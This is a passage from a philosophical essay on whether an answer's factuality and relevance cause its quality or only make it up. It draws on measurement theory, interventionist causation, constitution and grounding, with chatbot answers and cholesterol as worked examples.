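Both remedies apply to chatbot responses. A reader's overall impression of a response is separate from her opinion of its accuracy, and that opinion may influence the impression. The product F × R is only a combination of factuality and relevance, so anyone studying how it affects readers could leave out Q and study the effects of factuality and relevance instead.

### Causal and composite indicators

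Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, offer a way of answering Edwards. They argue that researchers have used the word "formative" for two kinds of indicator that have little in common. Causal indicators affect a construct that they do not completely determine:

η = α + γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

The coefficients are supposed to be real causal effects, and ζ covers everything else that influences the construct. Composite indicators are the ingredients of a combined score:

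C = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

This equation has no error term. The coefficients are weights that a researcher uses to calculate the score, and Bollen and Bauldry deny that they represent causal effects. (The third "C" in their title stands for covariates, such as age, which researchers control for but do not treat as measures of the construct.)

Their main example is how healthy people think they are. They used answers from 483 respondents to an American survey and treated three events as causal indicators: seeing a doctor because of illness in the past year, being in hospital or disabled in that year, and the same for the four years before. They treated the answers to two other questions, about self-rated health and satisfaction with health, as reflective indicators. Those two answers had a correlation of 0.56, as one would expect if they had a common cause. The two hospital questions had a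 correlation of −0.23. A statistical test rejected a model in which perceived health caused all five answers (p < 0.001) but did not reject the model with three causal and two reflective indicators (p = 0.44).

A causal reading is easy to accept here because a person's opinion of her health is clearly distinct from a stay in hospital. Socioeconomic status is a harder case. Bollen and Bauldry define it as a person's overall standing in a society's system of stratification and conclude that income, education and prestige are causal indicators of it. Lee, Cadogan and Chamberlain (2014), in *Material and Efficient Cause Interpretations of the Formative Model*, consider defining status as the combination of income, occupation and education, and conclude that status in that sense only summarizes the three.

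Lee and colleagues express the contrast in Aristotle's terms. A material cause is what something is made of, as a statue is made of bronze, while an efficient cause produces a change in something else. In an example they discuss, the number of glasses of each kind of drink that someone has had could serve as indicators of two variables. The glasses make up the first, the total amount of alcohol consumed, and help cause the second, drunkenness, which also depends on body weight and other factors.

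For composites, Bollen and Bauldry concede Edwards's point that the relation is not causal. They disagree with him about whether some constructs have indicators that both belong to the concept and cause it. Bollen and Bauldry require causal indicators to correspond to the construct's definition, which is awkward. If having money is part of what high standing means, it is hard to see how money could cause high standing. If standing is something else, such as the deference a person receives, money can certainly cause it, but then money seems no more a part of the concept than any other cause.

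*In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators* (Bollen and Diamantopoulos, 2017) answers seven common criticisms of these indicators, including the charges that constructs with such indicators do not exist independently of them and that the indicators are causes rather than measures. The paper replies that critics often fail to distinguish causal indicators from composite ones, argue in a circle, or blame causal indicators for problems that affect every kind of indicator. It would be circular, for example, to define a construct as the sum of its indicators and then object that it is nothing more than that sum.

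They call their article a minority report in its subtitle, and *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs* confirms that most authors now reject formative measurement. Part of the resistance concerns measurement rather than causation. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015) argue that a list of causes is not enough to identify a construct, and that we also need some of its effects. Knowing that someone has lost a job and moved house doesn't tell us whether we are measuring stress, loneliness or poverty.

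### Whether quality is more than its listed attributes

*Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* uses the error term ζ to distinguish two kinds of formative model, the causal-indicator model and the deterministic index. Lee and colleagues argue that a model whose indicators make up the construct should have no error term, because removing all the indicators would leave nothing of the construct.

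This works as a way of classifying models, but an error term is poor evidence about whether a particular relation is causal. Suppose quality also includes clarity, C, and that

Q = 0.5F + 0.3R + 0.2C

If a researcher recorded only factuality and relevance, some responses with the same F and R would differ in quality. An equation for quality based on those two attributes would need an error term to stand for 0.2C. That term would represent a part of quality the researcher had left out, so factuality would be no more a cause of quality than before. Lee and colleagues could fairly reply that the full formula is the real definition and needs no error term.

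The absence of an error term proves just as little. The equations for the gas grill had none, and they were causal.

Whether quality is more than its listed attributes is a separate question from whether those attributes cause it. Quality is almost certainly more than any short list of attributes, but that does not support the claim that they cause it.

An error term can also stand for mistakes in measurement. If a fact-checker wrongly rejects a true claim and puts F at 0.85 for the short answer, the calculated score is 0.68 instead of 0.72, but the answer is as good as before. The mistake is in the relation between F and the fact-checker's estimate of F. That relation is causal, because the text of the answer influences what the fact-checker writes down.

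### Estimated and stipulated weights

Researchers normally estimate the coefficients of causal indicators from data, because nobody could decide in advance how much a stay in hospital lowers people's opinion of their health. With a composite, someone can choose the weights, and that choice determines what the score means. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* calls the formative approach "measurement by fiat", because an analyst or some authority decrees which criteria make up the construct.

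Researchers can also estimate the weights of a composite by choosing those that best predict some outcome. Edwards quotes David Heise's 1972 warning that the meaning of such a composite depends as much on the outcome as on the indicators. In the worked example, for answers with R = 0.8, raising factuality by 0.1 adds 0.08 to the careful rater's score and nothing to the careless rater's. Choosing weights to best predict the careless rater's scores would therefore give factuality a weight of zero. If we called the resulting composite "quality", making an answer more factual would not improve its quality.

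Bollen and Bauldry turn this instability into a test. If several indicators cause a single construct, which then has several effects, the indicators' estimated weights should be about the same whichever effect the researcher uses, apart from differences of scale and sampling error. If the weights differ by more than that, the model is wrong somewhere. A model that treats ratings and benefits as effects of one construct would probably fail this test. Factuality affects whether the traveller catches her train but not the careless rater's scores, so it can't be affecting both outcomes through a single variable called quality.

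A reward model trained on preferences has, in effect, weights estimated from annotators' choices, which describe what those annotators tend to approve of. Whether what they approve of is quality depends on the annotators, unless one accepts a theory that quality consists in their approval.

### Scoring a response with a rubric

The oracle's list for the global warming question can serve as a rubric, with its importance scores as weights. Suppose a grader gives a response 0.9 for accuracy, 0.6 for completeness, 0.8 for clarity, 1.0 for format and 0.5 for conciseness. The weighted total is

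0.3 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.78

That total is a composite, so if someone corrects the response and its accuracy grade rises to 1.0, the total becomes 0.81 by arithmetic. The only open question about the weight is whether 0.3 was a good choice.

The causal-indicator model fits a reader's overall impression of the response. Inaccuracy lowers that impression if she notices it, and things the rubric omits, such as an irritating tone, may lower it too. To estimate these effects, researchers would need evidence of the impression besides the five grades. They could ask the reader how good the response was overall and whether she would use the chatbot again. They might discover that format matters twice as much to her as accuracy.

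The reflective model requires a single cause behind all five grades. One candidate is the ability of the language model that wrote the response, since more capable models tend to write more accurate, complete and clear answers. But if ability is the construct, an editor's correction to an answer leaves the construct unchanged even though it improves the quality of the response. Another candidate is the grader's general liking for the response, which may raise every grade. The grades would then correlate strongly, but that correlation would be a reason to distrust them.

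### Quality as a cause of benefit

We have not yet settled whether quality, once defined, can be a cause. *Constructed measures and causal inference* (VanderWeele, 2020) gives reasons for caution about claims like the common expectation that better answers do more good.

VanderWeele thinks the formative model is right that a measure is always a function of its indicators, and the reflective model is right that the indicators arise from an underlying reality. But he thinks that reality nearly always has many dimensions, and that the assumption in both traditional models that a single quantity has the causal effects is usually wrong.

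One of his examples comes from a study of 76,362 participants in the Nurses' Health Study. The quarter of participants with the highest social integration scores developed coronary heart disease at 0.79 times the rate of the quarter with the lowest. The score combined marriage, close friends, community groups and attendance at religious services. When the researchers examined these separately, attending services more than once a week was associated with a rate ratio of 0.82, while the ratios for the other components were close to 1, the value that indicates no difference. VanderWeele notes that other factors might explain the associations, but it would still be misleading to credit the benefit to social integration as such.

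The same can happen with Q. An answer with F = 0.9 and R = 0.8 has a quality of 0.72, and so does one with F = 0.8 and R = 0.9. Suppose a reader acts on one claim, picked at random, and benefits if it is true. Her chance of benefiting is then F. A third answer, with F = 0.9 and R = 0.9, has a quality of 0.81. Replacing the first answer with the third leaves her chance of benefiting unchanged, while replacing the second with the third raises it by 0.1, so raising quality from 0.72 to 0.81 has no single effect.

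VanderWeele shows that an average can still have a causal meaning if the analysis accounts for other influences on the outcome. It corresponds to a hypothetical trial in which each person receives one of the versions that share a score, drawn in the proportions in which they actually occur. If the two answers with a quality of 0.72 are equally common, the average chance of benefiting from them is 0.85, and the better answer raises it by 0.05. A different mixture would change the figure, even with the same definition of quality and the same behaviour from readers.

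Combined scores cause less trouble as outcomes. VanderWeele considers it reasonable to average several indicators if the people who use the average consider the indicators equally important. A developer can therefore use Q to compare two chatbots without assuming that Q has effects of its own, if the formula reflects what the developer cares about.

VanderWeele also wants researchers to define a construct before they choose indicators, and to state whether each indicator is necessary, sufficient or merely illustrative. Most rubrics leave this unspecified. The weighted rubric above makes no attribute necessary, since a response with no accuracy could still score 0.7.

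## Does the interventionist test count factuality as a cause of quality?

An obvious way to find out whether factuality causes quality is to change an answer's factuality and see whether its quality changes. Interventionist theories define causation by this kind of experiment. Roughly, X causes Y if changing X in the right way would change Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that this idea is popular among statisticians and designers of experiments, and that it also gives causal graphs their meaning. Below, quality means the property Q = F × R rather than ratings or benefits, since nobody disputes that factuality can cause those.

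### Woodward's definition

The philosopher James Woodward developed the best-known version of interventionism in his 2003 book *Making Things Happen*. Baumgartner sets out its two main definitions in *Rendering Interventionism and Non-Reductive Physicalism Compatible*. The first defines causes relative to a set of variables, V. X is a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y, or the probabilities of Y's values, while all the other variables in V stay fixed at some value. X is an indirect cause of Y if a chain of direct causes links them and some intervention on X would change Y while the variables outside the chain stay fixed.

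The second definition says what an intervention is. To count as an intervention variable in a test of whether X causes Y, a variable I must meet four conditions:

1. I causes X.
2. I acts as a switch for X's other causes, so that at some settings of I they no longer affect X.
3. Every causal path from I to Y goes through X.
4. I is statistically independent of every variable that causes Y by a path that does not go through X.

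Suppose we want to know whether factuality affects ratings, and I is an editor's decision to correct an answer. The third condition fails if the editor also attaches a note vouching for the answer, because the note might raise the rating even if the rater never notices the corrections. Placebo effects are a similar problem in medicine, where patients may recover because someone gave them a pill, whatever it contains. The fourth condition fails if the editor mostly corrects long answers, because length raises ratings by a path that doesn't go through factuality.

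The test gives sensible results when an edit meets all four conditions. Correcting the false claims in the short answer leaves its relevance and length unchanged. The careful rater's score rises, so factuality causes this rater's ratings, while the careless rater's score stays the same, so the test shows no effect for that rater.

The definition explains causation in causal terms, since an intervention is itself a kind of cause. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this need not make it viciously circular. The four conditions concern how I is related to X and to other causes of Y, so we can check them without already knowing whether X causes Y.

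### Running the test on quality

If quality replaces the rating, V contains F, R and Q. The same edit raises F from 0.9 to 1.0 while R, the only other variable, stays at 0.80, and Q rises from 0.72 to 0.80. The edit affects Q only through F. On a bare reading of Woodward's definition, F is therefore a direct cause of Q.

This reading is too broad because it counts some non-causal relations as causal. If an editor cuts an answer from 120 words to 60, its length in dozens of words falls from 10 to 5. By the same reasoning, the length in words causes the length in dozens of words, although these are two ways of stating one length.

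The trouble is clearer when we try to set Q itself. With the gas grill, someone could set the flame from outside, whatever the knob's position. The computer scientist Judea Pearl generalises this feature of causal equations as modularity. Each equation represents a separate mechanism, and we can disrupt one mechanism while leaving the others intact.

The equation Q = F × R defines quality, so there is no mechanism between the attributes and quality that an intervention could disrupt. An answer with F = 0.9 and R = 0.80 has a quality of 0.72 by definition. Someone could replace the equation with Q = 0.9 on paper while holding F and R fixed, but Q would then stand for something other than quality, such as a generous grade.

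The obstacle is logical rather than practical. Perhaps no physical process could change the moon's gravitational pull without also disturbing the tides in some other way. We can still use Newton's theory to work out what the tides would do if only the pull changed, and Woodward considers this enough to make sense of the claim that the moon causes the tides. But we could not use any theory to work out what would happen if F × R were 0.72 and Q were 0.9, because that description contradicts itself.

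The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore distinguishes two conceptions of intervention. On the first, we may replace any equation and calculate the result. On the second, a causal claim also requires that the intervention be possible, at least in the sense that we can describe it coherently. Under the first conception, a variable is a cause of any other variable that depends on it in the equations, so being a kitten rather than a lizard would be a cause of being warm-blooded. Some philosophers accept that result, while others prefer to look for causes that someone could change, such as genes.

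### Independent fixability

Woodward later stated a condition, independent fixability, that rules out the problematic models. A set of variables satisfies it if it is possible to set each variable to any of its values while setting all the others to any of theirs. "Possible" here means that no definition, law of logic or mathematics, or relation between part and whole prevents this.

To see how F, R and Q violate the condition, suppose that each can only be 0 or 1. Three such variables have eight combinations of values, but the definition of Q allows only four of them:

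| F | R | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

If we replace Q with a rating of good or bad, all eight combinations become possible, because a rater can dislike an answer that is true and relevant, or like one that is neither.

Leaving R out of the model does not solve the problem. Suppose the variables can again take any value from 0 to 1, and someone tries to set F to 0.5 and Q to 0.8. R would then have to be 1.6, which is impossible because an answer cannot have 160 relevant words in every 100.

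Keeping all three variables but removing the arrow from F to Q does not help either. Causal modellers normally assume the causal Markov condition, which says that once we know a variable's direct causes, it is independent of everything it does not affect. The condition applies when the model includes all common causes. Without an arrow or a common cause between them, F and Q would have to be uncorrelated. But if every answer in a batch has R = 0.8, quality rises and falls exactly with factuality. A modeller must therefore either leave out one of the variables or use a model that represents definitions separately from causes.

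Weslake (2024), in *Exclusion Excluded*, defends a very similar condition called independent manipulability. Weslake argues that a causal model should let us test, for each pair of variables, whether one directly causes the other. The test is trivial if the value of one variable already forces a value on the other, so only variables that don't constrain each other in this way are candidates for causal relations.

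Whether "factuality causes quality" is ill-defined or false depends on the role of the independent fixability condition. Baumgartner points out that if the condition is a precondition for using Woodward's definition, the definition doesn't apply to sets of variables that violate it. The sentence would then be ill-defined. For Weslake, the condition is part of the theory of causation, and a causal claim is true only if some legitimate model represents it as true. On this view the sentence is false, because no legitimate model relates factuality to quality.

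### Why a cause must be distinct from its effect

Independent fixability is a technical version of a requirement from David Hume, who argued in the eighteenth century that a cause and its effect are distinct, so we can always conceive of one without the other. We can imagine the grill's knob at 3 with no flame, but an answer with F = 0.9 and R = 0.80 must have a quality of 0.72 unless we change what "quality" means.

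The requirement became important again when David Lewis proposed a counterfactual theory of causation in 1973. In its simplest version, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Jaegwon Kim objected that many things depend on each other in this way without one causing the other. For instance, one event may depend on another because they share a part.

Kim's 1974 article "Noncausal Connections" discusses the death of Socrates, which made his wife Xanthippe a widow. If he had not died, she would not have become a widow then. But she became a widow at the moment he died, however far away she was, and no process had to travel from his cell to her. Her becoming a widow consisted in her husband's dying. Her grief was a separate event that could begin only once she knew of his death.

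Lewis's theory applies only to distinct events, and he later explained that overlapping events are not distinct, even if they are not identical. In the worked example, F and Q are not identical, since the short answer has F = 0.9 and Q = 0.72, and padding it lowers Q without changing F. But F is one of Q's factors, so the two are not distinct in the sense that causation requires. Weslake presents independent manipulability as a way to build Kim's lesson into the interventionist theory.

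The requirement also explains why the test gave the right result for ratings. The rater's judgement is an event that shares no part with the answer's factuality, and it can differ when the answer is the same.

### Can a higher-level property be a cause?

Philosophers have mostly debated independent fixability in connection with the problem of causal exclusion. Suppose a woman decides to raise her arm, and a process in her brain makes the arm rise. Many philosophers think that mental properties supervene on physical ones, meaning that nothing can change mentally without changing physically. If the brain process is enough to raise the arm, it is unclear what the decision could contribute.

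Some philosophers hoped that Woodward's theory would solve it, since changing people's decisions seems to change what they do. Baumgartner argues that the 2003 definitions imply the opposite. The argument runs as follows:

1. The brain process causes the arm to rise by a path that does not go through the decision.
2. By the fourth condition, an intervention on the decision must therefore be independent of the brain process.
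3. Because the decision supervenes on the brain process, any change in the decision comes with a change in the process.
4. So nobody can intervene on the decision with respect to the arm, and the decision does not cause it to rise.

Removing the brain process from the model would not help, because the fourth condition covers all causes of the effect, including those not in the model.

The same argument would rule out quality as a cause of anything that factuality and relevance cause. An editor who improves the short answer must change its factuality or its relevance, and either change might benefit the reader by a path that does not go through quality. No edit could therefore satisfy the fourth condition for the effect of Q on benefit, and under the 2003 definitions an answer's quality would never benefit the reader.

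Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, replies that such arguments rest on a mistake about which variables to hold fixed. The revised definitions make an exception for variables tied to the supposed cause or effect by supervenience or definition. An intervention on X may affect Y through a variable tied to X in this way, and we need not hold that variable fixed when we test whether X causes Y.

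A standard example shows why the exception is reasonable. Total cholesterol is the sum of high-density and low-density cholesterol, so nobody can change the total while keeping both parts the same. That is no reason to conclude that total cholesterol has no effect on heart disease. Similarly, on the revised definitions, raising Q by correcting false claims counts as an intervention on quality, and if the reader benefits more as a result, quality causes benefit.

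The example also shows that such a claim may give us little information. Low-density cholesterol promotes heart disease and high-density cholesterol prevents it, so a rise of 10 in the total may be harmful or helpful depending on which part rises. VanderWeele raises this problem for combined scores in general.

### Objections to Woodward's revision

Baumgartner doubts that the cholesterol example supports the conclusion about decisions. Total cholesterol is just the sum of its two parts, so it has no causal powers apart from theirs. Researchers are studying a single process, which they can describe in more or less detail. But many philosophers who want decisions to be causes also hold that mental properties are not reducible to physical ones. If a decision might have effects of its own, the brain process could distort a test of those effects, so a careful researcher would want to hold that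 process fixed.

The second objection is that no experiment could show whether the decision causes its physical effects. Suppose one causal graph has an arrow from the decision to those effects and another does not. The graphs differ only in what they predict would happen if the decision changed while the brain process stayed fixed, which supervenience makes impossible. Under the revised definitions, the graph with the arrow is always the correct one, so Baumgartner concludes that the definitions presuppose that decisions are causes and provide no evidence that they are. The alternative is to treat the arrow as a mere convention for drawing graphs.

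Weslake defends the interventionist with a smaller amendment, which requires interventions to be free of other causal paths only in models that contain both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Independent manipulability rules out putting the decision and the brain process in the same model, so the brain process can't interfere with the test. Weslake's reason is that we need to control only for causes we can vary independently. A stricter rule would leave us with no causes at all, since we can always define a new variable from any variable we are testing.

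The debate continues. In *Mental causation, interventionism, and probabilistic supervenience*, Gebharter and Sekatskaya (2024) present what they consider the strongest current form of the exclusion argument and propose a way to overcome it.

Baumgartner's objections are much weaker for Q than for decisions, because Q is reducible to F and R by definition. The claim that quality causes benefit just describes the effects of factuality and relevance in less detail. A developer could model F, R and benefit, or Q and benefit, but should not put all four variables in the same ordinary causal model.

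### Causation of quality instead of causation by quality

The exclusion debate is about whether a higher-level property can cause something else. Whether factuality causes quality is a different question, about whether a part of a higher-level property can cause that property. For example, a philosopher could consistently hold that total cholesterol causes heart disease and deny that low-density cholesterol causes total cholesterol.

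Part of the debate does carry over. Quality cannot change unless factuality or relevance changes, so anything that causes a change in quality also causes a change in at least one of the other two. For example, access to a timetable improves a chatbot's answers about trains by making them more factual, and cutting filler improves an answer by making it more relevant.

The exception in Woodward's revised definitions lets us ignore the parts of quality when we study the effects of quality on something else, such as a reader's benefit. It is much less helpful when the supposed cause is itself one of those parts. For example, giving the chatbot a timetable raises both factuality and quality. Under the revised definitions, this can count as an intervention on factuality with respect to quality, and also as an intervention on quality with respect to factuality. In each case the second variable changes,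 so we get the strange result that factuality and quality cause each other.

In *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, Baumgartner and Gebharter derive this kind of loop for mechanisms in general while examining an attempt to use interventions to identify constitution instead of causation.

### Mutual manipulability and fat-handed interventions

Craver's account of constitution includes a test, which he calls mutual manipulability, for whether something is a component of a mechanism. The activity of a part is constitutively relevant to the behaviour of the whole if some intervention on the part changes the behaviour of the whole, and some intervention on the behaviour of the whole changes the part.

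Baumgartner and Gebharter illustrate the test with the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. Certain cells release potassium and lose pressure, and their tissue collapses. A researcher can interfere with the folding by blocking the potassium channels, and can make the cells release potassium by touching the plant. The potassium release therefore seems to qualify as a component of the folding.

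Factuality seems to pass too, if we extend the test from parts in space to parts of a definition. Correcting an answer's claims makes it better, and some ways of making it better, such as giving the chatbot a timetable, make its claims more accurate. Cutting filler would improve the answer without changing its factuality, but the test requires only that some intervention on quality change factuality.

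The weak point of the test is the intervention on the whole. A touch affects the folding and the cells by separate paths, rather than changing the folding first and the cells afterwards. Researchers call such an intervention fat-handed. Under Woodward's 2003 definitions, it is not an intervention on the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter conclude that if we combine those definitions with Craver's test, no mechanism has any components.

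Under Woodward's revised definitions, the touch is an intervention, but part and whole then cause each other. Bert Leuridan accepts this sort of conclusion and regards constitution as a two-way form of causation, but most philosophers who study mechanisms do not accept it. Craver and William Bechtel give two reasons for rejecting it. Causes and effects do not overlap as parts and wholes do. Causes also come before their effects, whereas changes in a mechanism and its parts overlap in time.

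Baumgartner and Gebharter repair the theory by adding that X causes Y only if some possible intervention would change X at one time and Y at a strictly later time. The mimosa's cells collapse at the same time as its leaves fold, so neither event causes the other. The same goes for factuality and quality. The answer is better as soon as the editor replaces the false claim, although the rating and any benefit come later.

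Felipe Romero's *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) starts from a conflict between Woodward's theory, Craver's test, and arguments that causation between levels makes no sense. Romero argues that the conflict is only apparent. He too uses fat-handed interventions, which he says can explain how the levels are related without any causation between them.

Fat-handed interventions also make it hard to find evidence of constitution. If every touch affects the leaves and the cells by separate paths, the touches alone would explain why the two change together, even if the cells were not components of the folding. Baumgartner and Gebharter suggest looking for an intervention that changes the folding without affecting the cells. If researchers keep looking and never find one, constitution is the best explanation for their failure. This conclusion is provisional because a later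 experiment might find one.

The definition of Q guarantees that no edit can change quality without changing factuality or relevance, so there is no need to search for such an edit. But nobody has a complete definition of real quality, so searching for one there could be informative. If an editor improved an answer by putting its sentences in a clearer order, without making it more factual or relevant, that would show that there is more to quality than factuality and relevance.

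### Is grounding a kind of causation?

The case so far against calling factuality a cause relies on a sharp contrast between causing and constituting. Some philosophers reject this contrast. They discuss it in terms of grounding, the relation in which one fact holds in virtue of another. For example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists in virtue of Socrates's existence.

*Metaphysical Causation* (Wilson, 2018) argues that grounding is a type of causation. In ordinary causation, laws of nature connect the cause to the effect, as when a thrown stone breaks a window. In metaphysical causation, the connection depends on something else, such as logic or the nature of sets. On this view, the facts that F = 1.0 and R = 0.80 are together a sufficient metaphysical cause of Q being 0.80. Factuality alone is a contributory cause, like one of two people who move a heavy table together.

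Wilson's argument rests partly on similarities between causes and grounds. Both explain things, both come in sufficient and contributory forms, and both raise the same puzzles. For example, two members of a firing squad may each fire a shot that would have been enough to kill the prisoner, just as a potion may contain enough arsenic and enough strychnine for either to make it poisonous. Wilson thinks that a single relation best explains these parallels, and that a theory with one basic relation is simpler than a theory with two.

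Wilson also appeals to chains that combine causal and constitutive links. When a bowler's delivery hits the wicket in cricket, the rules make the batsman out, and we readily say that the delivery caused this. Similarly, we say that a timetable made a chatbot's answers better, although the last link, from factuality to quality, holds by definition. This is weak evidence that the last link is causal, because we could equally say that the timetable caused a change in factuality and that this change constituted an improvement.

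### The price of the unified view

Wilson knows that independent manipulability conflicts with this view and drops the requirement in cases of grounding. An intervention on a grounded fact may then be impossible, such as setting Q to 0.9 while F × R stays at 0.72. Wilson holds that we can still reason sensibly about what would follow from such an intervention. This has the advantage of removing the loop between factuality and quality. An impossible intervention on Q would leave F and R as they were, so factuality causes quality and not the reverse.

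However, this result depends on treating F and R as the inputs. Naomi Thompson has used mass, density and volume to question whether grounding always runs in one direction. For a uniform object, density times volume equals mass, so any two of the quantities fix the third. The formula doesn't determine which of the three depends on the others. Q = F × R has the same form, and its direction comes from our decision to define Q in terms of F and R. An interventionist model can represent that decision but can't provide independent evidence that the relation is causal.

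Wilson answers Kim that our intuitions about causation come from familiar cases, which involve laws of nature, and may mislead us about causation in general. Someone who thought of dinosaurs as scaly, lizard-like animals would have been surprised to hear that birds are dinosaurs, but the new classification could still be better. The comparison shows that the proposal isn't simply a misuse of the word "cause", but whether it is a better way to classify causes depends on what people need the word for.

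Jonathan Schaffer uses structural equations for both grounding and causation, but draws a more modest conclusion. According to Wilson, Schaffer treats them as two kinds of directed determination, neither of which is a form of the other. On this view, one could write Q = F × R as a structural equation that describes grounding. This would explain why it looks like the equation for the gas level in the grill, although only the grill's equation describes a causal process.

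Other philosophers think even the comparison goes too far. Sara Bernstein's *Grounding is not Causation* opposes the popular strategy of explaining grounding by comparing it to causation. Koslicki (2015), in *Where grounding and causation part ways*, argues against Schaffer that structural equations do not transfer smoothly from causation to grounding. Andersen, in *Running Causation Aground*, objects for the sake of causation, arguing that stretching causal models to fit grounding distorts the features that made them attractive.

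The most obvious difference between causes and grounds is timing. Causes usually come before their effects, while grounds usually hold at the same time as what they ground. Wilson replies that there may be exceptions on both sides, and that laws of nature typically connect different times while principles of logic and metaphysics do not. This explains the difference but does not remove it. The difference matters to someone improving a chatbot because they can usefully measure how often factuality leads to high ratings or to benefit, but there is no success rate to measure between factuality and quality.

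The dispute is also partly about words. For readers who dislike the original labels, Wilson offers to call the general relation "objective explanation" and its two kinds "grounding" and "causation". Under those labels, factuality would ground quality, not cause it. Wilson's theory would be the same, but the sentence "factuality causes quality" would change from true to false.

The table gives each position's verdict on that sentence when quality means Q.

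| Position | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Woodward's 2003 definitions alone | True | Changing F while R stays fixed changes Q. |
| The same definitions with independent fixability as a precondition | Ill-defined | The definitions do not apply to F and Q together. |
| Weslake | False | No legitimate causal model relates F to Q. |
| Hume, Kim and Lewis | False | F and Q are not distinct. |
| Woodward's revised definitions, applied to F and Q themselves | True | Changing F changes Q, but "quality causes factuality" is then true as well. |
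| Craver | False | Factuality is a constituent of quality. |
| Baumgartner and Gebharter | False | F never changes before Q does. |
| Wilson, with the original labels | True | Factuality partly grounds quality, and grounding is a kind of causation. |
| Schaffer | False | Factuality partly grounds quality, and grounding is a separate relation from causation. |
| Bernstein and Koslicki | False | Grounding is not causation. |

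## Putting definitions into a causal model

Suppose a developer has recorded the overall quality of a chatbot's answers and wants to know how often the answers mislead readers. The developer needs a model that includes both quality and factuality, because quality is what was recorded and false claims are what mislead readers. An ordinary causal model can't contain both, because nobody can set the two independently. Several formal methods keep both by representing the definition of quality separately from the causal relations.

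### Setting total cholesterol to "medium"

One method is to use a different kind of arrow for definitions. In *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, Spirtes and Scheines use bold arrows to link total cholesterol to its two parts, high-density cholesterol (HDL) and low-density cholesterol (LDL). Ordinary arrows run from the two parts to heart disease.

In their invented example, each part is either low or high. The total is low if both parts are low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The last two columns give the probability of heart disease in two versions of the example.

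| HDL | LDL | Total | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| High | Low | Medium | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Low | High | Medium | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| High | High | High | 0.3 | 0.8 |

In version 1, a treatment that sets total cholesterol to medium leaves a patient with a heart-disease probability of either 0.1 or 0.8, depending on which part is high. Spirtes and Scheines call such a manipulation ambiguous because the new total doesn't determine the values of the underlying variables that affect the heart.

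We could not find the right answer from data on untreated people. In version 1, 20% of people have high HDL and, independently, 40% have high LDL. So among people with a medium total, 73% have high LDL and 61% have heart disease. No drug that always worked in the same way would produce that 61% rate of heart disease.

A randomised trial could be misleading too. If the drug in the trial raised HDL and lowered LDL, the result would be 0.1, and the trial would not show that another drug with the same effect on total cholesterol could give 0.8. Spirtes and Scheines think it is better to report the whole range of possible effects, assign probabilities to the different ways of reaching the total, or answer "can't tell".

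In version 2, the probability of heart disease is 0.3 for both ways of reaching a medium total, so setting the total to medium has a determinate effect on heart disease. It has an ambiguous effect on another disease in the example, which depends only on HDL. The probability of that disease is 0.9 when HDL is high and 0.2 when it is low, and a medium total could result in either probability.

Ambiguity also limits what researchers can infer from data. Spirtes and Scheines consider a study that measures total cholesterol, heart disease and two other diseases, each of which depends on one part of the total. In version 1, an algorithm that assumes every manipulation is unambiguous returns "can't tell" for six of the twelve questions about how manipulating one of these variables would affect another. Allowing for ambiguity raises the number to ten. The definite answers this removes include a false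 one, that manipulating total cholesterol has no effect on the disease that depends on HDL.

### Two ways of improving a draft

The same problem arises for quality. Suppose 80 of a draft's 100 words are relevant (R = 0.8) and 72% of its claims are true (F = 0.72). Its quality is F × R = 0.576. An editor can raise this to 0.72 either by correcting claims until F = 0.9 or by replacing the filler with relevant words, keeping F the same, so that R = 1.0.

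The share of false claims is 0.10 after the corrections and 0.28 after the filler is removed. If a reader acts on one claim picked at random, that share is her chance of being misled, and only the corrections reduce it. Higher quality therefore has no single effect on the reader, as we would expect from VanderWeele's argument about combined scores.

For the careful rater in the worked example, the effect has a single value. Both edited answers have a quality of 0.72 and 100 words, so both get a rating of 1.22. If the editor had deleted the filler instead of replacing it, the answer would have had 80 words and a rating of 1.12. That difference would come from the rater's bias towards length, which is separate from the ambiguity in quality.

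In version 2 of the cholesterol example, once we know a person's total cholesterol, learning about the other two diseases does not improve our predictions of heart disease. This suggests a practical test of whether quality is all that matters for an outcome. If it is, knowing F as well as Q should not improve our predictions of that outcome. The careful rater's scores would pass this test among answers of equal length, but the rate at which readers are misled would fail it.

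### Constraints alongside causal equations

A bold arrow marks a relation as definitional, but it doesn't show how to calculate the result of setting the total. In *Causal Models with Constraints*, Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023) provide a way to do this, which they present as a formal version of Woodward's suggestions. Their models add a list of permitted combinations of values to the usual causal equations. The list would exclude, for example, an LDL of 120 and an HDL of 70 with a total of 180. The models also allow some variables to have no causal equation, so that a constraint can fix their values instead.

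In their simplest example, the weather determines the temperature in Celsius, and a vulnerable patient gets heatstroke at 40 degrees or more. The temperature in Fahrenheit has no causal equation, but a constraint ties it to the Celsius temperature by the usual conversion formula.

Suppose it is 35°C, which is 95°F, and we want to know what would happen at 104°F. If we set only the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the model has no solution, because the weather equation still holds the Celsius variable at 35 and the constraint forbids that combination. Under the rules of the formal language, any statement about the outcome then counts as true, including both "the patient gets heatstroke" and "the patient does not get heatstroke".

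Beckers and colleagues therefore introduce an operation that disconnects a variable from its causal equation, so that only the constraints determine its value. If we disconnect the Celsius variable and set the Fahrenheit variable to 104, the constraint sets Celsius to 40 and the patient gets heatstroke.

For the draft, causal equations set F to 0.72 and R to 0.8, and Q = F × R is a constraint. Another causal equation sets the reader's chance of being misled to 1 − F.

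| Change to the draft | F | R | Q | Chance of being misled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
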